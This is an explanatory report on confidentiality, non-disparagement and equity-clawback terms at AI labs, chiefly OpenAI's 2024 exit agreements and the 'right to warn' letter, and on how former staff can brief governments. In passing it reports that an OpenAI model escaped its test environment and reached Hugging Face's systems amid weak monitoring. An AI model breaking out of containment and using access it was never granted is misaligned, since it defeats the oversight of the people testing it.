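# Non-disparagement and confidentiality agreements at AI labs, and what former staff can tell governments

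## What lab staff sign, and how governments hear from them

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, ask their staff to sign contracts that restrict them from revealing company secrets or criticizing the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) are the best-known examples. Many of the restrictions continue after a person leaves, sometimes for life. The practice did not begin with AI labs, and many kinds of American employers use similar terms. The contracts matter more at AI labs because governments are trying to oversee a technology that few people outside the companies have seen up close, and former employees are among those few. Public interest in the subject dates largely from May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described an OpenAI exit agreement that forbade criticism for life and put a leaver's earned equity at risk (quoted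 in Willison, 2024).

### On joining

New employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), before they start work, promising not to disclose certain information or use it outside the job. Hrdy and Seaman's *Beyond Trade Secrecy* cites a survey of more than 33,000 people, which estimated that roughly 57 percent of US workers were under such an agreement. AI companies usually pair the NDA with an invention assignment agreement, which makes the employee's inventions the company's property. The law firm Fenwick, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advises AI companies to keep both agreements up to date and to monitor whether staff comply.

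The law already protects trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A contract can cover much more. Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022) criticize US law for giving companies enormous latitude to decide what counts as confidential. Google used that latitude in an agreement, reproduced by Hrdy and Seaman, that covered "any information in any form that relates to Google or Google's business", provided it was not generally known. The information did not have to be valuable or sensitive, so the agreement would cover the date of a meeting as well as an unpublished test showing that a model can help with a cyberattack. Hrdy and Seaman also found that the agreements in their sample almost never set an end date for the duty of confidentiality, though the sample came from federal trade secret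 lawsuits, and agreements that end up in court may be stricter than average.

Labs have good reasons to want these agreements. A competitor that learned an unpublished training method could save a great deal of work, and a detailed account of how to get round a model's safeguards would help criminals. Even *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note that argues for reform, accepts that protecting proprietary information is important. But the agreements are too broad, because the same clause that protects a training method also covers evidence that somebody skipped a safety test.

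Confidentiality agreements usually cover non-public facts. Hrdy and Seaman found that some are worded so broadly that they cover public information too, although a US appeals court refused to enforce one in 2020, partly for that reason. Google's wording excluded anything generally known. A former employee bound only by a contract like that may call the company's published safety policy inadequate. A non-disparagement clause would prohibit this, because it is a promise not to criticise the company and can cover true statements and opinions based entirely on public facts. Truth is a defence to a defamation claim, but generally not to a claim that someone broke such a promise.

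Most discussion of these clauses concerns departing employees, but some employees sign one when they join. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that many staff at Google DeepMind in London had signed one as a condition of employment. People who sign before starting a job cannot know what they might later want to criticise.

### The equity grant

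Much of a lab employee's pay can come as equity, a share in the company's value. Employees earn the grant in instalments as they work, and the part they have already earned is called vested equity. Vested equity can be less secure than salary already paid, because the grant terms may let the company cancel it or take it back (a clawback) if the holder breaks some other promise or fails to sign a later document.

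Private companies can also apply pressure less openly, by excluding someone from share sales. Because the shares do not trade on an exchange, staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Anyone excluded keeps their shares, but those shares are worth little to them until the policy changes.

An equity grant can therefore affect speech without mentioning it, if the equity depends on a document that the employee will first see on leaving.

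### On leaving

The usual leaving document is a separation agreement. Its main part is a general release, in which the departing person gives up legal claims against the employer, such as those over unpaid wages or discrimination. The company normally offers something in return, often severance pay. The agreement can also include other promises, and a non-disparagement clause is a common one. Someone who declines to sign makes none of these promises but is still bound by everything they agreed to when they joined.

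Separation agreements may also contain a non-interference clause, which protects the company's relationships with customers, suppliers and other partners. People can read such a clause very differently. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post about former staff of that company, originally described OpenAI's version as forbidding anything that might harm its business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it was meant only to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships, and the post was updated with a note that he might be right. On the broad reading, a former employee who urged a legislator to regulate the company could be in breach, but on Hilton's she would not be. Hilton's reading seems more natural for a clause about business relationships, but a person deciding whether to speak has to consider that the company's lawyers might prefer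 the broad one.

Some agreements are themselves secret. According to Piper's summary, former OpenAI staff were not allowed even to acknowledge that theirs existed. An official who asks a former employee whether they are free to talk about a subject may therefore get a dishonest answer or none.

A lab may ask departing staff to sign an exit certification, which typically states that they have returned company material and understand their continuing duties. Fenwick recommends the certification alongside the return of devices and a forensic review of the leaver's accounts.

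Confidentiality agreements, non-disparagement clauses and non-interference clauses restrict different things. Suppose a researcher who tested models for dangerous abilities has just resigned, and she tells an official that an unreleased model failed a test. Because that fact is not public, she has broken her confidentiality agreement unless a law protects the report. The next day she says that the company's published safety policy is too weak to rely on. A non-disparagement clause would cover that remark, even though it discloses no secret. If the official's department also buys software from the company and she persuades it to cancel the contract, a non-interference clause becomes relevant, even if every fact she used came from a newspaper.

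### Enforcement, and why weak clauses still work

A company that believes a former employee has broken one of these promises can sue for damages, which is money to compensate for its loss. It can also ask for an injunction, a court order forbidding the person to speak. Hrdy and Seaman found that most of the confidentiality agreements they studied provided for injunctions, and nearly half provided for attorney's fees and costs. An individual facing a very large company may fear the fees more than the damages.

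Many contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object that companies use these clauses to keep disputes out of view. Officials then lose the chance to learn of a safety problem from a public court file. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* extends arbitration even to job applicants, although it expressly preserves their right to report to a government agency.

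A company can, however, cancel a former employee's equity or block its sale without first going to a tribunal. The former employee must then decide whether to sue. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

It is often hard to tell whether a court would uphold these agreements, and sometimes it would not. In January 2022 a California trial court held Google's confidentiality agreement void because it was so broad that it kept people from using their ordinary skills and experience in another job. That ruling concerned competition between employers and did not settle what staff may tell officials. The case had also been running since 2016. A lawyer may well tell an employee that a clause is probably invalid, but that proving it could take five years.

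This helps explain why well-advised companies keep using terms they know to be invalid. Sullivan, a scholar of employment law, says the obvious reason is that the other party does not realise the term is unenforceable, or will not risk the cost of proving it.

*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) reports a field experiment on a related kind of clause, the noncompete, which forbids a person to work for a competitor. The researchers made about 14,000 offers of short-term work to freelance recruiters and randomly varied whether the contract contained a noncompete and how prominent it was. When the clause was on page seven, half of the workers who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. The researchers detected no effect on moves to a competitor until the firm sent an exit message reminding workers of their obligations. After the message, such moves fell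 by 36 percent among people with a prominent clause and by 52 percent among people with a buried one. Noncompetes deterred moves even in states where courts do not enforce them.

Recruiters doing a one-hour task differ greatly from AI researchers with lawyers and valuable equity, and changing jobs is different from talking to a regulator. Still, Cowgill and colleagues suggest that their account of inattention and uncertainty may apply to confidentiality agreements, and an exit certification at a lab serves much the same function as the firm's message. But telling employees that their noncompetes are unenforceable may make them more willing to look for other jobs, according to evidence noted in a review on Jotwell, a site that discusses legal scholarship.

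California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped firms from using NDAs to conceal illegal conduct at work. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises a study of millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers. After the laws passed, reviews contained more negative information in industries where NDAs were more common. Mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent and the average rating fell by about 6 percent. We can't infer much from this about the size of the effect at AI labs, since the reviewers were warning job seekers about bad workplaces, but the study makes it hard to believe that broad clauses have no effect on what staff say.

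Staff at Google DeepMind reported the same fear in 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned that October over military and surveillance uses of Google's products, had prepared herself to be dismissed, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that "being sued by Google is different". She spoke out anyway, and in early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against people who criticised it after leaving. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google had begun to remove the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones, and a spokesperson said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. The executive's assurance is useful, but Google could withdraw it more easily than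 it could an amended contract.

### How officials hear from former staff

Officials want this information because the companies hold most of it and choose much of what to pass on. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, current and former lab employees wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, but had only weak obligations to tell governments. In 2026, for example, members of the US Congress questioned OpenAI after one of its models had escaped its test environment during a security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI replied on 31 August. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote again in October. Two employees had warned executives months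 before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the August reply had not mentioned the warning. A former employee could have told the lawmakers what to ask. But former staff saw only part of the company, their knowledge ages quickly, and some leave with a grievance, so officials need more than one account to check what they are told.

The most formal way to pass on such knowledge is to report it to a regulator or law enforcement office. The former employee writes down what she believes went wrong and sends it to a state attorney general or a body such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US laws on investments and company disclosure. The recipient may be able to demand documents from the company and open an investigation. Legal protection against retaliation, such as dismissal or a lawsuit, often depends on what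 she reports and to whom.

A legislative committee can invite a former employee to testify voluntarily. The testimony is usually public, so the company's lawyers can compare each answer with her contract. She decides beforehand what to leave out, and the committee may never learn what she omitted.

A former employee subpoenaed to testify must by law answer or contest the demand, so she can explain to her former employer that she did not volunteer. But legislators in the minority often cannot compel anyone to testify. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath in August 2026, only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. The Democrats sent OpenAI written questions.

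Governments also hold consultations, in which they publish a proposal and invite anyone to comment. A former employee can often write a useful response without revealing confidential information, since the question is whether a rule would work. In a consultation, the non-disparagement clause is more likely to be an obstacle than the confidentiality clause, because it is hard to explain why a safety rule is necessary without suggesting that some company would otherwise behave badly.

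Much of the advice is informal. A legislator's aide calls a former researcher to ask whether a definition in a draft bill makes sense, or an official meets one for coffee. People are probably franker in these conversations than in a hearing. But there may be no record of what they said, so a researcher who later needs to show that she was making a report to the government may have trouble proving it.

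Finally, a former employee may take a government job or an advisory post. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute. Someone in such a job can shape for years what the government asks of the labs, and may have to judge a former employer's work. Conflict-of-interest rules may require them to give up their equity in the company, which removes one financial threat, but the rules do not cancel any confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements they signed when they joined or left.

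## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

In May 2024, former OpenAI employees leaked hundreds of pages of the company's exit and equity documents, so the wording of its contracts is unusually easy to check. The threat to equity came from several documents, some of which employees accepted with their equity and the rest of which they saw only when they left.

### From the equity grant to the exit letter

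OpenAI's staff held units in a holding company called Aestas rather than ordinary shares. The units carried a claim on future profits. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release. If she did not, the company would cancel all her units, including vested ones, effective from the day she left, and reclaim any profits it had paid her since.

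New employees had little reason to worry about this, because the clause in the Aestas agreement described only a release of claims and did not mention criticism. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and there were only three limits on what OpenAI could demand in it. The release could not take away a leaver's right to indemnification (the company's cover for certain legal liabilities), her right to profits that OpenAI had failed to pay through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or her right to sue over anything that happened after she left. A leaver could in principle have sent a bare waiver of claims drafted by her own lawyer instead, but OpenAI could have rejected it as unacceptable, and she would then have had to dispute the rejection with her equity at stake.

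The exit letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned mostly covers laptops, key cards and health insurance. In one sentence, OpenAI told those with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep the units.

The final terms of the release made it void unless the employee signed within seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative refused. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email, which Vox quoted, warning that not signing "could impact your equity". An employee who missed the seven-day deadline still had most of the 60 days left, but had nothing to sign unless OpenAI issued a new copy. The release also included a statement that the signer had used a lawyer or had chosen not to, although employees had only a week to find one.

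### Control over sales

Some people still refused to sign. After one former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed its approach. In later documents, it told him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events", rather than threatening to cancel his units. Tender events, or tender offers, are sales that a private company arranges for holders of its equity.

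The Aestas agreement let OpenAI decide when a tender offer took place, how many units people could sell, at what price, and which holders could take part. Holders also needed the company's consent to transfer units in any other way. Beth Barnes, a former employee who now leads research at the AI evaluation organisation METR, recalled in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had not let her donate her equity or give it to another employee. Threatening to exclude people from tender offers could therefore be nearly as effective as threatening to cancel their equity.

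Two more clauses could affect even former employees who had signed everything. OpenAI could buy back their units at any time for cash at fair market value, which would deny them any later gains. It could also cancel vested units, at its sole discretion, after removing the holder from Aestas on certain grounds. Losing one's job was a ground for removal but not, by itself, for cancellation, although Vox described the power as covering any employee the company dismissed. One ground that did permit cancellation was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". A company could plausibly reach that conclusion about a prominent critic.

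Former staff still depend on the company for a chance to sell their equity. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting his own company that July. He was trying not to think about his locked-up vested equity, which he called a "huge proportion of my net worth". He did not describe any threat, but a person in his position has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whether or not he has signed an agreement.

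### What the release contained

OpenAI offered leavers no severance pay for signing. Under the first paragraph of the General Release, the leaver receives only her own vested units. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Leavers had a possible defence, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI was giving them what they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always been conditional on a release. That reply is stronger for the waiver of claims, which the equity papers had mentioned, than for the promise not to criticise the company, which the Aestas agreement had not mentioned.

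The waiver was broad enough to cover claims for retaliation and for whistleblowing under federal or state law, except where the law forbids people to waive them. An employee whom OpenAI had punished for reporting a safety problem could therefore have signed away her claim, along with ordinary employment claims such as disputes over holiday pay.

The secrecy clause required her to keep the agreement's terms completely confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, but she was liable if any of them told someone else. Strictly, the clause covers only the terms, although Piper's summary said it covered the agreement's existence. The distinction would have made little difference, because anyone who said "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would have been disclosing a term.

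The non-disparagement clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party. It had no end date and protected OpenAI's officers, directors, affiliates and equity holders as well as the company. It applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a departing employee could have argued that a measured technical criticism was not meant to harm anyone. But the clause made no exception for true statements. Barnes, who signed, recalled assuming that it could not possibly let OpenAI sue her for saying something true and reasonable. She may have been right, and lawyers have since advised her that the whole agreement is unlikely to be enforceable. However, she would have had to make her case to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, who would normally order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

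The signer accepted "liability for all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, with no upper limit. In theory this could have been ruinous, but OpenAI would have had to prove its loss, and it's hard to show what a critical blog post costs a company then valued at about $80 billion. The same paragraph also let OpenAI recover the leaver's equity once it had established a breach, which was the more realistic threat because it required no proof of loss.

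The release also repeated the duty of confidentiality and defined the protected information to include "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies". It kept fully in force the confidentiality agreement that staff had signed when they joined.

### The exceptions for government

A former employee could have complained to a federal labour agency without breaking this contract. The release preserved her right to give information to, or take part in, "any claim, hearing or investigation before any state or federal agency". Under a second exception, deep in a block of capital letters about arbitration, the duty to arbitrate did not stop her from communicating with government agencies. The non-disparagement paragraph preserved any protected rights that the law does not let people sign away, though most readers would need a lawyer to identify them.

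These exceptions did not cover everything an official might want. Congress is not a federal agency in the ordinary sense, Britain's AI Security Institute is not one at all, and a call from a legislator's aide is neither a hearing nor an investigation. If a court or agency ordered a signer to speak, she could comply only as far as the order required, and she had to promptly notify OpenAI's human resources department of the order in writing. The company would then have learned of a subpoena that the official might have preferred to keep quiet. Signers also gave up any further money from OpenAI for taking part in an agency's investigation. Whistleblowers later complained to the SEC about these contracts.

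### How far non-interference reached

The same paragraph contained the non-interference clause, which Jacob Hilton read as a ban on stealing business relationships. It protected OpenAI's dealings with its staff and job candidates, founders, investors, suppliers and the companies in its portfolio. Someone who co-wrote *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* replied that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts, damages or impairs business, and that with such a long list the clause seemed to cover almost any effect on the company, including on its valuation.

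The wording favours Hilton, since the clause protects relationships with particular groups, which do not include governments or customers. But someone who advised an investor not to invest, or warned a job candidate that the safety team lacked resources, would have been much closer to a breach. Courts often read an ambiguous term against the side that drafted it, but the release excluded that rule, so a departing employee could not count on ambiguities being read in their favour.

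Another participant in the discussion, less worried about the wording, pointed out that the lead author of a safety test on which OpenAI did badly might reasonably fear losing money if the test displeased the company, whether or not it counted as disparagement. This seems right for people with unsold equity, and winning the argument about non-interference would not have removed their fear.

### April and May 2024

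Daniel Kokotajlo announced in April 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the release, and estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Sayidali and colleagues valued the equity at nearly $2 million. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

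In mid-May Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him, resigned. Leike's first public message was "I resigned". On 17 May Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, offered an explanation for why former staff generally stayed silent. She had seen the exit agreement, which imposed a lifelong ban on criticism and put vested equity at risk. After publication, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources saw this as a change of policy. When she asked the company whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

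Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a slightly different account in an internal message, writing that the provision had existed since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. If so, some people at OpenAI knew about the problem weeks before the press did.

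Vox published Piper's second report on 22 May, reproducing the documents and naming the people who had signed them. Kwon, as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, had signed the exit letter with the 60-day warning. The release had a signature block for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Altman's signature appeared three times on the Aestas agreement of April 2023, which contained the cancellation clause and the power to choose who could sell. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

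Kwon's signature is harder to explain than Altman's. Altman signed the Aestas agreement, which runs to more than fifty pages of dense tax and partnership terms, and chief executives do sign such documents without reading them. His signature proves that he was responsible for the clause, but not that he knew about it. Kwon was the company's senior lawyer, and the letter he signed was short and gave the warning in one plain sentence. But the published copy has the exact date removed, so it is not possible to tell whether he signed before or after his team noticed the provision.

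Altman and other executives took questions from staff about the contract on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees had asked a court for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying about the agreements, in a statement covered by Futurism. This is an allegation, and Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but it shows that at least one insider who followed the controversy did not believe the apology.

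OpenAI has consistently said that it never took back anyone's vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". None of the leaked papers or interviews contradicts this. But by Vox's account most leavers gave in and signed, so the company rarely had reason to carry out the threat. OpenAI could also have excluded someone from a sale without cancelling their units, and its statement would still be true. When Vox asked about excluding people who had refused to sign, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work", but did not mention those who had refused.

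### The release emails

OpenAI announced on 22 May that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It sent messages to former staff the next day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted OpenAI's central assurance that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed the exit papers. BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees* noted that Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full memo online.

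Not everyone got the same message. Former employees compared theirs in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*:

| Recipient | What OpenAI wrote | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee quoting one version | It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | Whether OpenAI could change its mind |
| Someone employed in 2017, before staff had equity | It "is releasing" the person from non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions | Whether the secrecy clause still applied |
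| Barnes | It would release her from those two provisions in the general release, and did not intend to enforce them in other documents | Whether an email could change the contract |

The first version covers the whole agreement, including the secrecy clause, but it states only what the company intends, which can change. The second is a firmer commitment but covers fewer of the agreement's promises. It does not name the non-interference clause, although the part of that clause about employees resembles a ban on soliciting them.

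The 2017 employee wanted to announce publicly that he or she had been released from the non-disparagement promise, but was apparently still bound not to reveal that the promise had existed. The employee asked human resources for permission and got it, and suspected that others might be keeping quiet for the same reason. If an official had asked such a person about conflicts of interest, he or she might not have answered, even after being released from the promise.

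Barnes raised the more technical doubt. The release could be amended only by "a writing signed by the Parties", and an email from human resources may not qualify. This is a fair point, but probably not a serious danger. The same paragraph of the release treats a waiver, in which one side gives up a right, separately from an amendment, and does not expressly require both parties to sign it. Courts are also reluctant to let a company go back on a written assurance after people have relied on it. OpenAI would have had to sue a former employee for criticism it had told her in writing she could make, and the publicity would have been terrible. Still, OpenAI could easily have settled the matter with a countersigned page.

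The exception for mutual agreements left some former staff bound. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to disparage the leaver, so both sides would lose that protection if it were cancelled. Piper believed this group included Sutskever and probably the OpenAI staff who had left to lead Anthropic. Hilton guessed that it included only the original Anthropic departures and perhaps a handful of other senior people. The group may well be small, but it includes people governments are especially likely to consult, and OpenAI published no list of them.

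### How many people were released

Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of its former employees, which could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. By the start of June 2024, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* had counted more than 500 people who might have signed, and only five who had publicly reported their release. It suggested that many had never received the email. It expressed particular concern about the silence of former staff who had gone on to work in AI policy, some of them in government.

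Piper disagreed in the comments. She had interviewed around half a dozen former employees before the announcement, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing in common that would have let the company single them out. Many others had since confirmed that they had been released too. Nobody had contacted her, even anonymously, to say that they were still bound by an ordinary one-sided agreement. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but in every case she knew of, they could be released by asking.

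One of the sceptics replied that people who are still bound cannot say so. That is a good reason to discount public silence, but it counts less against Piper's evidence, because her sources had been willing to talk to her while they were bound. If OpenAI had released a random half of its former staff, the chance that six out of six had been released would be below 2 percent. If it had missed one person in five, the chance would be about 26 percent, so the six cases alone cannot rule out that it missed a sizeable minority. The further confirmations make that less likely, though people who talk to journalists are not a random sample. The figure of five in 500 is much weaker evidence, since the 500 included people who may never have signed, and most people don't want to attach their names to a controversy. Piper's conclusion that OpenAI released the great majority of those who signed after 2019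 is probably correct.

Former employees' confidentiality agreements stayed in force, however, and OpenAI can still punish people for what it regards as misuse of information. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. They said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information.

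## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and contract terms at other labs

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI promised to drop its non-disparagement clauses, thirteen current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had agreed to let most former staff criticise it, but the signatories also wanted a safe way to report confidential information about risks, to regulators first and to the public if that failed.

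### Who signed, and what they asked for

Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and four of those still did. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former OpenAI employees, signed by name. The other six from OpenAI signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic.

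All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, so Nanda was the only named signatory working at a lab. Two former OpenAI employees also stayed anonymous, although the company had by then told many former employees that they could speak. They may have doubted the promise or just wanted to work in the industry again.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern neural networks, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook.

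The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
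3. It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

This list omits legislators and public institutes that test models but have no regulatory powers. The principles would still let a former employee share her opinions with anyone, including them. But if she wanted to show a legislative committee a confidential test result in private, the anonymous process would not clearly cover that, and the promise not to retaliate applies only to public disclosures. The signatories probably did not mean to exclude committees, but a company's lawyer could read the text that way.

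The companies initially committed to very little. OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments, according to TIME. She did not say whether OpenAI accepted the letter's four principles. Google DeepMind did not respond to the magazine.

### How well the argument holds up

The signatories began by writing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change this. They gave no example, but many readers would have thought of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. That episode is good evidence that the board was weak, but poorer evidence that financial interests had overridden safety concerns, because the board never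 clearly explained what the dispute was about.

If companies will not restrain themselves, governments need access to the companies' information. The signatories said that labs hold substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of various risks. This claim is the strongest part of the argument. Labs now publish long reports on how they tested their main models, but they choose what goes into them. OpenAI's reply to Congress in August 2026, for example, left out the two employees' warning about poor monitoring.

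The letter's claim that companies had "only weak obligations" to share such information with governments was less convincing, even in 2024. TIME noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to tell the Commerce Department how they planned to build their systems and test them for safety, and that the European Union had just passed a comprehensive AI law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which made the claim more accurate in the United States for a while, but newer rules have since made it less so. The EU's rules for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025 and include a duty to report serious incidents. The following month, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. These laws help, but they rely on the company to recognise an incident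 and describe it honestly, and an employee may be the only person who can tell an official that its report is incomplete.

The signatories also said that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns, except to the very companies" that might be ignoring them. Taken literally, this was an exaggeration. Even OpenAI's harsh release allowed former staff to give information to a federal or state agency's investigation, and the signatories could voice their concerns in an open letter because it contained no secrets. But the agreements did prevent them from disclosing the evidence behind those concerns. If someone says "I believe the safeguards are inadequate" but can't describe a single test, the company can easily contradict them, and officials have little to act on.

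Several labs have scaled back their bans on criticism, but confidentiality agreements, which were the signatories' main complaint, remain in place. It was much easier for the companies to give up the right to punish criticism than to let former staff decide which internal documents a regulator should see.

Finally, the signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. That was broadly right, though some laws also protect people who warn of serious danger when nobody has broken a rule. The new reporting duties have reduced the problem. In June 2024, a researcher whose employer had hidden a dangerous test result might have had no violation to report. Once the law requires companies to report incidents, hiding one is illegal, and much of ordinary whistleblower law begins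 to apply. Each new safety rule likewise extends protection to people who report breaches of it. Protection remains weak for dangers that legislators have not thought of, which may well include the ones that a researcher at a leading lab would notice first.

The signatories wrote that "so long as there is no effective government oversight", employees are among the few people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. As oversight improves, there is a competent official for employees to tell. That makes it harder to justify publishing a company's secrets, but it strengthens the case for letting employees share them with the official.

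### Trade secrets, trust and individual judgement

A company can reasonably object that information about risk is often commercially valuable too. A useful account of how a model got round its safeguards has to describe the safeguards, and a competitor or a criminal could learn from it. The signatories accepted that reports should avoid "releasing confidential information unnecessarily", and they protected trade secrets when they asked for a culture of open criticism. They did not repeat that protection in the principle on disclosing confidential information as a last resort. Repeating it would have defeated the principle's purpose, since a company can call almost anything a trade secret. But without it, a former employee could publish a valuable method and still claim the letter's protection if she thought the public needed to know.

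The objection is much weaker when the recipient is a regulator. Officials handle tax returns, drug formulas and weapons designs, and can be punished for leaking them. Some risk to the company remains, because officials sometimes leak and hackers sometimes break into government systems.

Trust inside teams is a subtler problem. Safety researchers depend on colleagues to invite them to meetings, show them early results and admit when something has gone wrong. If the people building a product believe a safety researcher may later publish what she hears, they have a reason to stop inviting her. She would then be legally free to warn the government but would know less about what was going wrong. This worry is more than an excuse for secrecy, because people are more candid when they expect others to keep their confidences.

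The letter partly addresses this worry. Its signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. Colleagues would then have less reason to fear that their remarks would end up in a newspaper. But if only five people saw a test result, a report about it will not stay anonymous for long, however secure the software is. An official who receives an anonymous report may also be unable to ask the follow-up questions needed to check it.

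Employees can also be wrong. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, cautions that people who criticise an employer are not necessarily impartial, and may misjudge a risk or lack the wider business context. The signatories proposed sending concerns to a board, a regulator or an independent body with relevant expertise, any of which could check them. But they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. In practice the employee would decide, and an employee convinced of a danger will tend to see a regulator's refusal as a failure of the process.

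These objections apply mainly to publishing confidential material. They give a company little reason to forbid criticism based on public facts or to keep a former employee from talking to a regulator. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who advised the signatories without charge, called employees "an important line of safety defense" and said that fear of retribution would shut it down, TIME reported.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

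Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In the summer of 2024, a critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that, according to private information, the company had asked at least some employees to promise never to disparage it or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that it had "never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity". He confirmed that it had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had concluded that the practice conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

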